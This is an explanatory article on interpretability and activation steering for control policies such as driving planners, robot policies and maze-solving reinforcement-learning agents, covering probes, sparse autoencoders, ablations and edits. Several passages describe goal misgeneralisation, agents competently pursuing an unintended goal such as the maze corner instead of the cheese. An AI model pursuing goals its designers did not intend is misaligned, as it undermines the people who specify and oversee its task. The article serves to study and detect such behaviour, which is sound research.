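# Reading and steering the internal activations of driving planners, robot policies and reinforcement-learning agents

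## Control networks and what it means to read or edit them

A control network, or policy, is a neural network that turns observations such as sensor readings into actions. Such networks drive cars, fly quadrotors, move robot arms and play video games. To choose an action, the network computes many intermediate numbers called activations. Some of them track things a person would recognise, such as the location of a goal, a car ahead or an instruction to turn left. Engineers can copy activations out while the network runs to look for an unwanted goal or a coming failure. They can also overwrite activations to change the network's behaviour without retraining it, which is usually called steering.

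Interest in these methods grew as end-to-end networks replaced older designs. A conventional self-driving system chains separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, and engineers can test each module on its own. An end-to-end network merges them. According to *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026), this removes the interfaces that allowed module-level testing, and engineers fall back on rounds of new data and retraining, guided mainly by best guesses. Working with activations is an attempt to recover some of the ability to inspect the system.

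### One camera frame, from pixels to a path

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a driving planner simple enough to follow from end to end. It uses one front-facing camera. Software scales and crops each frame to 512 by 512 pixels and passes it to a vision backbone, an image network already trained to describe pictures in general. The backbone and a small adapter turn the frame into a 32-by-32 grid of visual tokens, each a list of 384 numbers for one patch of the image.

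The planner also receives the car's last four seconds of motion (96 numbers) and a route instruction of straight, left or right (three more). A linear layer converts these 99 numbers into a list of 384, called the query. The query then passes through four processing blocks, each of which compares it with all 1,024 visual tokens and mixes in information from those that match it best. After the fourth block, the query combines information about the instruction, recent motion and scene.

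A small network expands this final query into 50 candidate manoeuvres, each a sequence of 20 accelerations and turning rates at quarter-second intervals. A motion model converts each sequence into a five-second path. At each step, it moves the car along its heading by speed times the interval, and updates the heading using the turning rate and the speed using the acceleration. A scoring head predicts each path's average distance from the one the human driver took, and the planner outputs the path with the smallest predicted distance.

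The query, the visual tokens and everything else the network computes from a particular frame are activations. In a simple layer, h = σ(Wx + b), the input x and the activation h change with every frame, while the weights W and b keep the values set in training (σ is a fixed function applied to each number). For example, Gagvani and colleagues used an image editor to turn a green traffic light red and left the motion history and route instruction unchanged. The weights were the same for both images, but the activations shifted, and the selected path changed from driving forward to a full stop.

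Activations can also be far fewer than weights. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent with 3.5 million weights but only 32,768 activations at one layer about halfway through the network. Changing a single one of those activations often sent the agent somewhere else. A policy is called frozen if its weights don't change during such work.

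The choice of layer affects what an edit can change. Gagvani and colleagues read the query after each of the four blocks. They edited the query after the last block and let the planner compute new candidates and scores from it. Motzkus and Bernhard, working on other planners, read one vector per candidate path immediately before the scoring stage. An edit there can re-rank the candidates but cannot create a better one.

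Interpreting an activation also requires knowing which inputs influenced it. Gagvani and colleagues split the final query into features, components that each ideally represent one property, and measured how much each input made those features vary. On its own, the route instruction accounted for 26.1% of the variation, past motion for 24.0% and the image for 14.3%. Most of the rest came from combinations of the three. A pattern that appears whenever the car brakes may therefore depend more on the car's past speed than on anything in the image.

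### How policies learn, and which ones contain a language model

Most driving planners and robot-arm policies start with imitation learning. The developer collects observations o_i and the action or path y_i that an expert chose for each. Training then adjusts the weights θ to minimise the average error, (1/N) Σ L(y_i, π_θ(o_i)), where π_θ is the policy and L measures the error on each example. Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and training adjusts the weights to increase the expected total reward.

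Many driving systems now combine the two. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys planners that first learn by imitation and are then refined with rewards, comparisons between behaviours or a stronger teacher. The training method gives a first hint of what to look for inside a policy, because recordings can fail to show which cue the expert was responding to, and several different goals can earn the same reward.

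Policies also differ in whether they contain a language model. Maze agents, quadrotor policies and many driving planners, including the one above, do not. To build a vision-language-action model (VLA), developers take a model trained on web images and text and fine-tune it on robot demonstrations to output motion. The 7-billion-parameter model in *OpenVLA* (2024) combines a visual encoder with the language model Llama 2 and was trained on 970,000 demonstrations. Because language models output text tokens, OpenVLA's developers divided each dimension of the robot's action into 256 bins and reassigned the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary to represent those bins (*Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026).

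According to *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, most newer VLAs instead attach a smaller network, the action expert, to the language backbone. The expert generates continuous movements and in some designs draws on every level of the backbone. Researchers can therefore read activations from the backbone, which is shaped by text and images, or from the expert, which is shaped by motor commands. A policy that accepts instructions in words is a VLA only if it is built on a pretrained vision-language model. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) makes this distinction when it groups existing policies.

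General-purpose language models have recently begun to control robots. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a simulated housework competition, handed 14 tasks to an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could solve some that the entry's trained policy could not. Outside users reach such a model only through its interface, so they cannot read or edit its activations.

### Unwanted goals, unwanted habits and plain incompetence

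CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a reward only for reaching the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right and getting the coin earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

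This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The reward in CoinRun was correct, so a badly written objective was not the cause. More varied training helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found far fewer failures when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level coped with coins placed anywhere.

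Any description of an agent's goal is a hypothesis. Langosco and colleagues' agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than simply moving right, so they made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases.

"Goal" may be the wrong word for a tendency like this. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares two explanations of a trajectory τ. One treats the policy as an agent optimising some reward, and the other treats it as a device following fixed rules. Goal misgeneralisation requires low reward and p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ) on average. In a small grid world, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of agency to a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old location, and 0.067 to one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation is intractable for large environments, so the test can't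 be applied to a self-driving car.

More recently, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents and offered them pairs of objects they had not met together. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted through a second. In simple mazes, at least, these tendencies are consistent enough to be called preferences.

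An unwanted habit is a narrower problem, in which the policy has the right overall task but relies on a cue that merely accompanied the expert's action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which a network trained on images that include the dashboard learns to brake when the brake light is on. The light is an effect of braking, but it predicts braking very well in the recordings. The paper also cites an earlier driving experiment in a video game, which compared two networks that differed only in whether they received the car's past positions. The network that received them fitted held-out recordings better but had nearly twice as many collisions when it drove.

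Such habits are still common. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, list driving policies that keep a stopped car stopped, policies that repeat their previous action and robot policies that ignore the instruction. They call these failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and note a dispute over whether confusion about causes or a shift in the data explains them. In one of the planners that Motzkus and Bernhard examined, a feature that responds to a car close ahead also influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. Relying on the car ahead in this way is reasonable in most traffic, but not behind a driver who runs a red light.

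A control network can also fail simply from lack of skill, without a rival goal or misleading cue. For example, the CoinRun agent sometimes dies or gets stuck, and a robot gripper may close a moment too soon and drop the object.

These problems call for different evidence. To show an unwanted goal, a tester has to separate the intended target from its stand-in and observe the system competently pursuing the stand-in. To show a habit, the tester changes the suspected cue while holding the real cause fixed, for instance by removing the lead car and leaving the light red. A tester can predict a competence failure without explaining it if a signal in the activations rises before failures and stays low otherwise. An edit can weaken a habit or redirect a goal that the network already represents, but it can do little if the network never learned the skill. In that case, activations are more useful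 for a runtime monitor, which watches the system and raises an alarm or hands over to a fallback.

### Errors that feed back

Much of the work on reading and editing activations began with language models, where each word the model produces becomes input for the next. A controller's output affects its next input through the physical world. If an edit changes the steering angle, the car moves differently and the next camera frame shows a different road. The edit then also affects how the network processes that frame.

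*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how an imitator's errors can compound. If it errs with probability ε on situations the expert met, it can make up to T²ε expected mistakes over T steps of its own driving, because one error leads to situations missing from the recordings, where further errors are more likely. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, the bound is 10 mistakes. If errors did not affect later inputs, the expected number would be 0.1.

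Errors can grow faster with continuous actions than with discrete tokens, for which the growth is at most polynomial in the number of steps. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that for some control problems the error during execution exceeds the training error by a factor exponential in the number of steps, even if the expert is smooth and the physical system damps disturbances by itself. Their result covers imitators that are smooth and deterministic or add only simple noise. Policies can avoid this exponential growth if they commit to several actions at a time, generate actions by a more complex random process, or are trained on data with enough spread.

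Both results concern mistakes left over from training, and neither shows how an activation edit will behave. An edit does enter the same loop, though. A single frame can't reveal whether a slight leftward push on every frame will fade as the policy recentres the car or carry the car to a part of the road where the policy is unreliable.

The testing method therefore matters a great deal. Open-loop evaluation scores a policy's outputs on recorded data, so the policy's actions don't affect what it observes next. Closed-loop evaluation lets the actions change later observations, in simulation or on hardware. Open-loop evaluation takes few resources and is repeatable, but *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that "it never confronts the model with the consequences of its own actions".

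*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published open-loop and closed-loop results. For seven planners, the distance between planned and recorded paths had no significant correlation with driving quality in simulation (rank correlation −0.36, where −1 would be perfect prediction). The planner with the smallest error, 0.73, had the second-worst driving score. Scores on NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark that measures collisions, road boundaries and progress, correlated much more strongly with driving quality in simulation (0.90), though across only eight planners. NAVSIM still misranked some of them. SafeDrive, a very cautious planner, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in simulation, where slow driving is penalized. An edit meant to make a car more careful could easily run into the same problem.

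Closed-loop scores also have weaknesses. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they depend on the simulator's physics, on the controller that converts paths into pedal and steering commands, and on chance. But they remain the only direct evidence of what an edit does over time. Gagvani and colleagues tested their planner only open-loop, so their results show that edits change the planned path but don't show how a car would perform after following such paths for a minute.

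Anyone who wants to apply these methods to a particular policy has five questions to answer:

1. What is there to detect? A goal, a habit and a coming failure each need their own test cases, and a signal that works for one may be useless for another.
2. Where should one read? The options include the vision backbone, the planner's query, the layer before the scores and, in a VLA, the language backbone or the action expert.
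3. How should one edit? Someone has to choose which numbers to change, by how much, and whether to change them on every frame or only after an alarm.
4. How should one test the edit? The target behaviour has to change in closed loop, and ordinary driving or handling must not get worse.
5. What should one show an assessor? An edit alters behaviour while every weight stays the same, so earlier test results may no longer describe the system. The developer needs a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it has to cover the network and the edit together.

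## How to find a representation and edit it

To read and edit a policy's activations, an engineer usually starts by running the frozen policy on many inputs and saving the activations at one layer. They then look for a direction or feature that tracks some property, such as a car close ahead, and test whether the policy's output depends on that direction or feature. Finally, they change its strength while the policy runs.

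### Choosing a layer

A useful layer has to contain the property and influence the action. Motzkus and Bernhard wanted a layer that summarises all the inputs, feeds directly into the scores and holds a moderate number of values, around 256 per candidate path. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) edited a quadrotor policy at a 30-value layer, the first to combine the drone's own state with information about its neighbours and nearby obstacles.

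Transformers complicate the choice of activations because they hold a separate one for every token. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) average the activations over all tokens and fit a separate linear probe at each layer. The layer where a property is easiest to read may be a poor one to edit. In their tests, an edit of fixed size had less effect in later layers, perhaps partly because activations there are larger.

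### Finding a direction from labelled examples

The simplest method is the difference of means. The engineer sorts saved activations into a set A with the property and a set B without it, then subtracts one average from the other:

v = (1/|A|) Σ_{h in A} h − (1/|B|) Σ_{h in B} h

If the average activation is (3, 1) with a car ahead and (1, 1) without one, the difference is v = (2, 0). Calculating v takes almost no computing, but v contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of frames. If the frames with a car ahead mostly come from slow traffic, v also points towards low speed.

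A linear probe predicts the property from the activation, ŷ = w·h + b. Training chooses w and b to minimise the error on labelled examples, using squared error for a quantity such as speed and cross-entropy for a yes-or-no property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the name to Alain and Bengio, who in 2017 used linear classifiers to measure what can easily be read from each layer of a network. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a probe can separate the two groups better than a difference of means because its training uses every activation, not only the two averages.

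Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) compared such methods on frozen vision backbones in *SwordBench*. With one backbone, a linear probe detected attributes such as smiling in photographs of faces with an average score of 0.88, and difference of means scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then erased each direction from the activations for photographs that lacked the attribute, which ideally changes nothing. A classifier that predicted the person's sex from the edited activations lost 0.02 percentage points of accuracy when they erased the probe's direction and 15.3 when they erased the difference-of-means direction.

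The order reversed for images with an artificial watermark. In one test, erasing the difference-of-means direction undid 89% of the accuracy loss that the watermark caused, while erasing the probe's direction undid 61%.

A probe therefore seems the better choice for ordinary recordings, where many properties occur together. Difference of means works well if the engineer can produce matched pairs that differ in one thing, for instance by rendering the same simulated road with and without a lead car. It also needs fewer labels. In Zaigrajew and colleagues' tests, the difference-of-means direction settled after 50 to 100 examples per group for watermarks and about 300 for faces, while probes were still improving on faces at 500.

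### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

With either method, the engineer has to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels at the start. It is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features:

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

ĥ = W_dec z + b

The encoder computes a value for every feature, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding the columns of W_dec, each multiplied by its feature's value, so column d_i is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, (1/N) Σ ‖h − ĥ‖². After training, someone has to work out what each feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

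Some features never reach the top k. These dead features get no training signal from the reconstruction loss and stay useless. Motzkus and Bernhard add a loss term that raises the values of inactive features before the TopK step until they can compete again. They also tried several sizes of SAE, inserting each into a planner that scores 0.524 on a NAVSIM driving benchmark without one:

| Features | Active at once (k) | Dead features | Variance explained | Driving score |
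|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 7.8% | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 8.6% | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 6.9% | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 4.5% | 99.2% | 0.552 |

Variance explained, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, is a poor guide to driving quality here. The SAE with 128 features explained more variance than the one with 64 but led to worse driving. One of the largest SAEs raised the score above the unmodified planner's with no features edited. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the 256-feature version because larger SAEs tended to spread speed and route information over many features and were more likely to memorise particular scenes.

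Good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are real either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the known features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The features they recovered were mostly the common ones. In a driving planner, the missing features could include those that represent rare hazards.

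Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on language-model activations while keeping the feature directions close to random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. SAEs with completely random directions did worse at editing, so training contributes something. But an SAE can yield features with plausible names even if it has learned very little.

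Standard benchmarks may not reveal the difference. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four similar SAE designs three times each and found that, on several common benchmark scores, a different design scored best in each repetition. A more direct test for a control policy is to insert the SAE and measure how well the policy drives or flies.

How much computing an SAE needs depends on its scale. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a data-centre GPU for each language-model SAE. Das and colleagues' SAE is small enough to run 100 times a second on a quadrotor's microcontroller.

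### Testing whether the policy uses the property

A property can be readable from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that an activation may contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. To find out whether the network uses a property, the engineer has to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

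Ablation means setting a feature to zero, or to its average over the data, and measuring the change in the output. The average is often safer, because the feature may never be zero in normal operation.

Activation swapping uses two inputs, a source and a target. The engineer runs the network on both, copies part of the source's activation into the same layer of the target's run, and lets that run finish. If the target's output moves towards the source's output, the copied part carries information that the network uses.

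Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied probes and swaps to a vision transformer that counts shapes. In the final layers, probes recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy from the tokens covering a shape, but swapping those tokens between an image of two shapes and an image of one did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, yet swapping a shape's token flipped the answer. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy alone would therefore have meant editing values that had no influence on the output.

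A swap that has no effect is not conclusive, because other tokens may hold a copy of the same information. Swapping several tokens together can help rule this out.

Testing features one at a time is slow. With 1,024 features, exact ablation takes 1,024 extra runs for every example. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a gradient approximation:

effect of feature i ≈ (∂f/∂z_i) · (z_i − z̄_i)

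Here f is the output and z̄_i is the feature's average. One backward pass gives the gradients for all features at once. The approximation assumes that the output changes linearly with each feature, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a score is the smaller of z and 1, where z is a feature with a value of 3 and an average of 0. The gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but setting z to its average would lower the score from 1 to 0.

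Motzkus and Bernhard therefore use attribution patching only to draw up a shortlist twice as long as the set of features they want. They then replace each shortlisted feature with its average value and measure the exact effect. This removes false positives from the shortlist but cannot recover important features that attribution patching missed.

### Making the edit

The simplest edit adds the same vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to every activation, giving h′ = h + αv. The engineer finds a suitable α by trial and error. To erase a property, the engineer subtracts the part of the activation that lies along a direction v of length 1, giving h′ = h − (v·h)v.

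An engineer can scale an SAE feature by a factor m, so that z′_i = m·z_i, or remove it by setting m to zero. Das and colleagues also add an offset and train a small second policy to choose m and the offset at each step.

There are two ways to put the edited feature back into the network. One replaces the whole activation with the decoder's output, W_dec z′ + b, which also inserts the SAE's reconstruction error on every frame, even when m = 1. The other adds only the change, h′ = h + (z′_i − z_i)d_i, and preserves the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Suppose h = (1, 2), the SAE reconstructs it as (0.9, 2.1), and the unwanted feature contributes (0.5, 0). Removing the feature by full replacement gives (0.4, 2.1), whereas adding only the change gives (0.5, 2).

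*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses the change-only method in a vision encoder. This method seems preferable unless there is a reason to pass the whole activation through the SAE. It takes a similar amount of compute, since the SAE's encoder still has to calculate the feature's value.

A probe also allows a more precise edit, which is the smallest change u that moves its reading ŷ to a chosen target t:

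u = (t − ŷ) · w/‖w‖²

If h = (1, 2), w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0, the probe's reading is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The engineer wants a reading of 3. Because w has length 1, the formula gives u = (3 − 2.2)w = 0.8w = (0.48, 0.64). The edited activation is h + u = (1.48, 2.64), and the new reading is 0.888 + 2.112 = 3.

This edit has length 0.8. To get the same reading by changing only the second number, the engineer would have to add 1.0 to it. Any movement at right angles to w lengthens the edit without changing the reading, so the shortest edit runs along w.

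The size of the change depends on the input. If the probe reads 2.9 on another frame, the formula adds only 0.1w, while a fixed addition of 0.8w would push the reading to 3.7. The engineer can also set an acceptable range and edit the activation only when the reading falls outside it. Buurmeijer and colleagues applied this rule to VLAs and measured about 1% extra running time. If the policy has many tokens and the probe reads their average, adding u to every token is the smallest change that shifts the average by u.

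The formula guarantees only the probe's output. Buurmeijer and colleagues treat reading a property (observability) and steering it (controllability) as separate. Steering needs its own test on the robot's behaviour.

### Failures that a good score can hide

A probe can learn to calculate a property that the policy never represents. For example, if an activation contains the distance to the car ahead and the closing speed, a flexible nonlinear probe could divide the distance by the speed to get the time to collision, even if the policy never computes it. A linear probe is less able to do this, but it can still memorise its training set when the activation has hundreds of values and there are few examples.

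To check for this, the engineer can train the same kind of probe on shuffled labels, on the policy's raw inputs and on an untrained copy of the network. If these probes do about as well on new data, the original accuracy is weak evidence of what the policy has learned. Comparing linear and nonlinear probes also helps show whether the extra flexibility is needed. In Zaigrajew and colleagues' face and skin-lesion tests, nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones.

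Splitting neighbouring video frames between the training and test sets can also inflate the scores, because a probe may recognise the street instead of the property. Motzkus and Bernhard hold out entire driving logs for testing. They also lower an SAE's rating if a classifier can predict from the SAE's features which scenario a frame came from.

A direction or feature can also mix several properties, and this can't be seen from its detection accuracy. In the face photographs, difference of means and AurA, a method that weights each activation value by how well it alone detects the attribute, both scored 0.83 at detection. Erasing AurA's direction from photographs without the attribute lowered accuracy by 0.62 points, compared with 15.3 for difference of means. One can test for mixing by applying the edit to inputs that lack the target property and measuring what else changes.

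The edit can also push the activation outside the region that activations occupied in training. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41r from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping coordinates eventually causes this for almost any shape. They also found that mean-difference edits and SAE reconstructions shift language-model activations away from their natural distribution.

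Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer has weights W and a change v to the activation h satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and that layer's output stays the same. Other departures activate pathways that ordinary inputs never use. The edit may then produce the desired output in the test but unexpected behavior in other situations.

The distance from an edited activation to the nearest natural one is a poor check on whether the edit is sound. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in networks so that they knew which edits relied on those pathways. In a small artificial classifier, a distance threshold that caught 90% of the bad edits also flagged 95% of the harmless ones.

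Their alternative limits every later unit to its range on ordinary inputs and measures how much of the edit's effect disappears. At the same 90% setting, this check flagged none of the harmless edits. In language models, the check became unreliable when each unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. Without planted pathways, under 1% of successful edits in two families of language models relied on out-of-range activity, but about 30% did in one test on a third family. The range check is therefore worth running, but an edit that passes it may still be unsafe.

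*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curved surface where natural activations lie, instead of in a straight line. If a network represents heading as points on a circle, for example, a straight path from north to south passes through the centre, where there are no natural activations. This method requires enough data to map the surface first.

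### Random-direction and reconstruction-only controls

Almost any large enough disturbance will change what a policy does, so to show that a particular direction matters, an engineer should compare its effect with the effects of random directions of the same length. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) uses 22 random directions as a baseline for a probe, and the same approach works for edits. If the chosen direction were no different from the 22 random ones, it would have the largest effect one time in 23, or about 4% of the time.

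However, random directions can be too weak a baseline. In a layer with 384 values, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.05, and activations may barely vary along it. Random SAE features are a stronger baseline, provided they are active.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared how removing different features changed a language model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered to both a probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered mainly to the probe and 1% for random features. The sets had equal numbers of features, but removing the random ones barely changed the model's output probabilities, possibly because many were inactive. A stricter control would also match the sets by how much removing them changes the activation.

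Edits that pass the whole activation through an SAE need a reconstruction-only control, in which the policy runs with the SAE inserted but no feature changed. In Das and colleagues' quadrotor experiments, inserting the SAE did little harm, raising formation error from 0.280 to 0.284 and lowering the share of collision-free flights from 99.5% to 99.1%.

In Motzkus and Bernhard's planner, inserting the chosen SAE lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.496, and zeroing three features then raised it to 0.593. That is 0.096 above the score with the unedited SAE, but only 0.069 above the original planner's score. With no features edited, driving scores differ by up to 0.134 among the five SAEs in the table, so zeroing three random features would be a useful comparison.

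## Finding and redirecting the goal of a maze-solving agent

Mini and colleagues believed they were the first to locate a goal representation inside a trained policy network. They studied a simulated mouse in a maze, controlled by one of 15 networks trained to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues, who also built the CoinRun agent, had trained the networks. During training, the cheese for network n was always somewhere in the top-right n-by-n squares of the maze. Mini and colleagues mostly examined the network with n = 5.

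This network receives the whole maze as a 64-by-64 colour image and chooses whether to move up, down, left or right, or stay put. It has 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. It trained on 100,000 generated mazes for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese.

When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes walks to it and sometimes ignores it and heads for the top-right corner. The corner is an odd goal for this network to have learned, because with n = 5 the cheese could be several squares away, so reaching the corner often earned nothing. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents kept using location as a stand-in for cheese until the training region was quite large.

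### Predicting which goal the agent will pursue

Mini and colleagues first checked whether the agent's choice between the cheese and the corner depends on the maze or is close to random. They looked for mazes where the routes to the two split at a junction, which they call the decision square. Of 10,000 mazes, 5,239 had such a junction and had the cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right equally often.

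They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of reaching the cheese from three distances:

P(cheese) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, d₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and d₃ is the straight-line distance between those two points. All three weights are negative, so greater distances make the agent less likely to go for the cheese. On held-out mazes, the regression reduced the share of wrong guesses from 28.6% to 17.6%.

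The distance from cheese to corner matters most. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9%, whereas dropping either of the others lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. The effect of d₃ surprised Mini and colleagues, because a good planner would consider only the length of the route. They concluded that cheese close by in the image attracts the agent even if the route to it is long. This is their least secure result, because the two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated (0.89), and when they repeated the regression on 13 of the networks, the weight on d₃ was zero in three and positive in one.

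The goals of reaching the cheese and reaching the corner don't fully describe the agent's behavior. In some mazes it goes to neither, and in one it settles in a dead end well below the corner.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues displayed these grids as images and moved the cheese. In 11 channels, a patch of positive values moved with the cheese.

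To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers swapped the activations of these 11 channels between mazes. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, a swap between mazes with cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, such swaps changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases, compared with 40% for swaps from mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

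They also compared these channels with 11 others chosen at random, this time averaging the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes:

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location differed. However, most of their effect remained when the location was the same, so they may also carry other information. Mini and colleagues had expected a stronger result. They suggest that the channels they picked may have an unusually large influence on actions in general, and that averaging over the whole maze can hide large changes at a few important squares.

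### Moving the target

If the channels tell the rest of the network where the cheese is, writing a false location into them should redirect the agent. The simplest edit changes one activation at every step:

h′[55, i, j] = 5.5

Here 55 is the channel and (i, j) is the grid cell that corresponds to the target square. All other activations keep their values. Mini and colleagues chose the value 5.5 by trial and error on a single maze. The agent often walked to the chosen area instead of the real cheese, but for some targets the edit did not redirect it.

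To measure this over many targets, they removed the cheese and calculated a normalised path probability for each square:

P = (π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy π gives to each of the t correct moves along the shortest path. On 13-by-13 mazes it averaged 0.647 with the channel 55 edit. Setting the matching activation in all 11 channels to 1.0 raised it to 0.695.

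The chance of following a whole route is lower than these per-move figures. If the probability were 0.647 at every move, the agent would complete a ten-step path without deviating 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time. Its arrival rate would be higher than these percentages, because it could also arrive after a pause or a detour.

The edits work best where the agent was already inclined to go. With seven channels edited, the average probability was about 0.9 for targets on the route from the start to the top-right corner, but under 0.3 for targets 25 steps off that route. The edit still raised the probability above the unedited agent's at every distance.

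Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of these edits, so the network must have ways of registering the cheese besides these 11 channels. Someone trying to remove a goal by editing only the channels they had found would likewise miss the network's other ways of registering it.

### Adding and subtracting whole vectors

The second kind of edit changes the entire layer. The "cheese vector" is the difference between two runs on the same maze m, one with cheese at position c and one without:

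v_cheese = h(m, c, s₀) − h(m, ∅, s₀)

Both runs have the mouse at its starting square s₀. Mini and colleagues then subtracted this vector from the layer's activations at every step. At the starting square, this gives exactly the activations of the same maze without cheese, so the edit must work there. Its success is only informative after the mouse has moved, when the edited activations no longer have to match those of the maze without cheese.

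Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector cut the agent's median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the agent's movements incoherent, so the effect doesn't come merely from disturbing the activations. In some mazes the edited agent behaved just like an unedited agent in a maze without cheese, though in at least one it did not.

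For the "top-right vector", the researchers altered the maze itself. They opened a corridor to the extreme top-right square, giving a new maze m′, and calculated

v_corner = h(m′, c, s₀) − h(m, c, s₀)

The formula in the paper's main text reverses the subtraction, but the appendix and a post by co-author Turner both use the order given here. The post is one of four in the group's collection *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023).

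Adding v_corner makes the agent more likely to head for the corner, even in the maze where it would otherwise stop at the dead end. In one maze that Turner examined, adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding the full vector had a strong one. Adding five times the vector had little further effect, and at 20 times the agent's behaviour broke down. Adding v_corner while subtracting the cheese vector combined the two effects.

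Each vector works in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector doesn't make the agent more attracted to cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector doesn't make it less attracted to the corner. Turner could not explain either result. One possibility is that the vectors change what the network detects in the maze without changing its preferences. Subtracting the cheese vector would then hide the cheese, while adding it would have no effect because the network already detects the cheese. Adding the top-right vector would signal an open corridor, while subtracting it would have no effect because there is no such corridor to remove.

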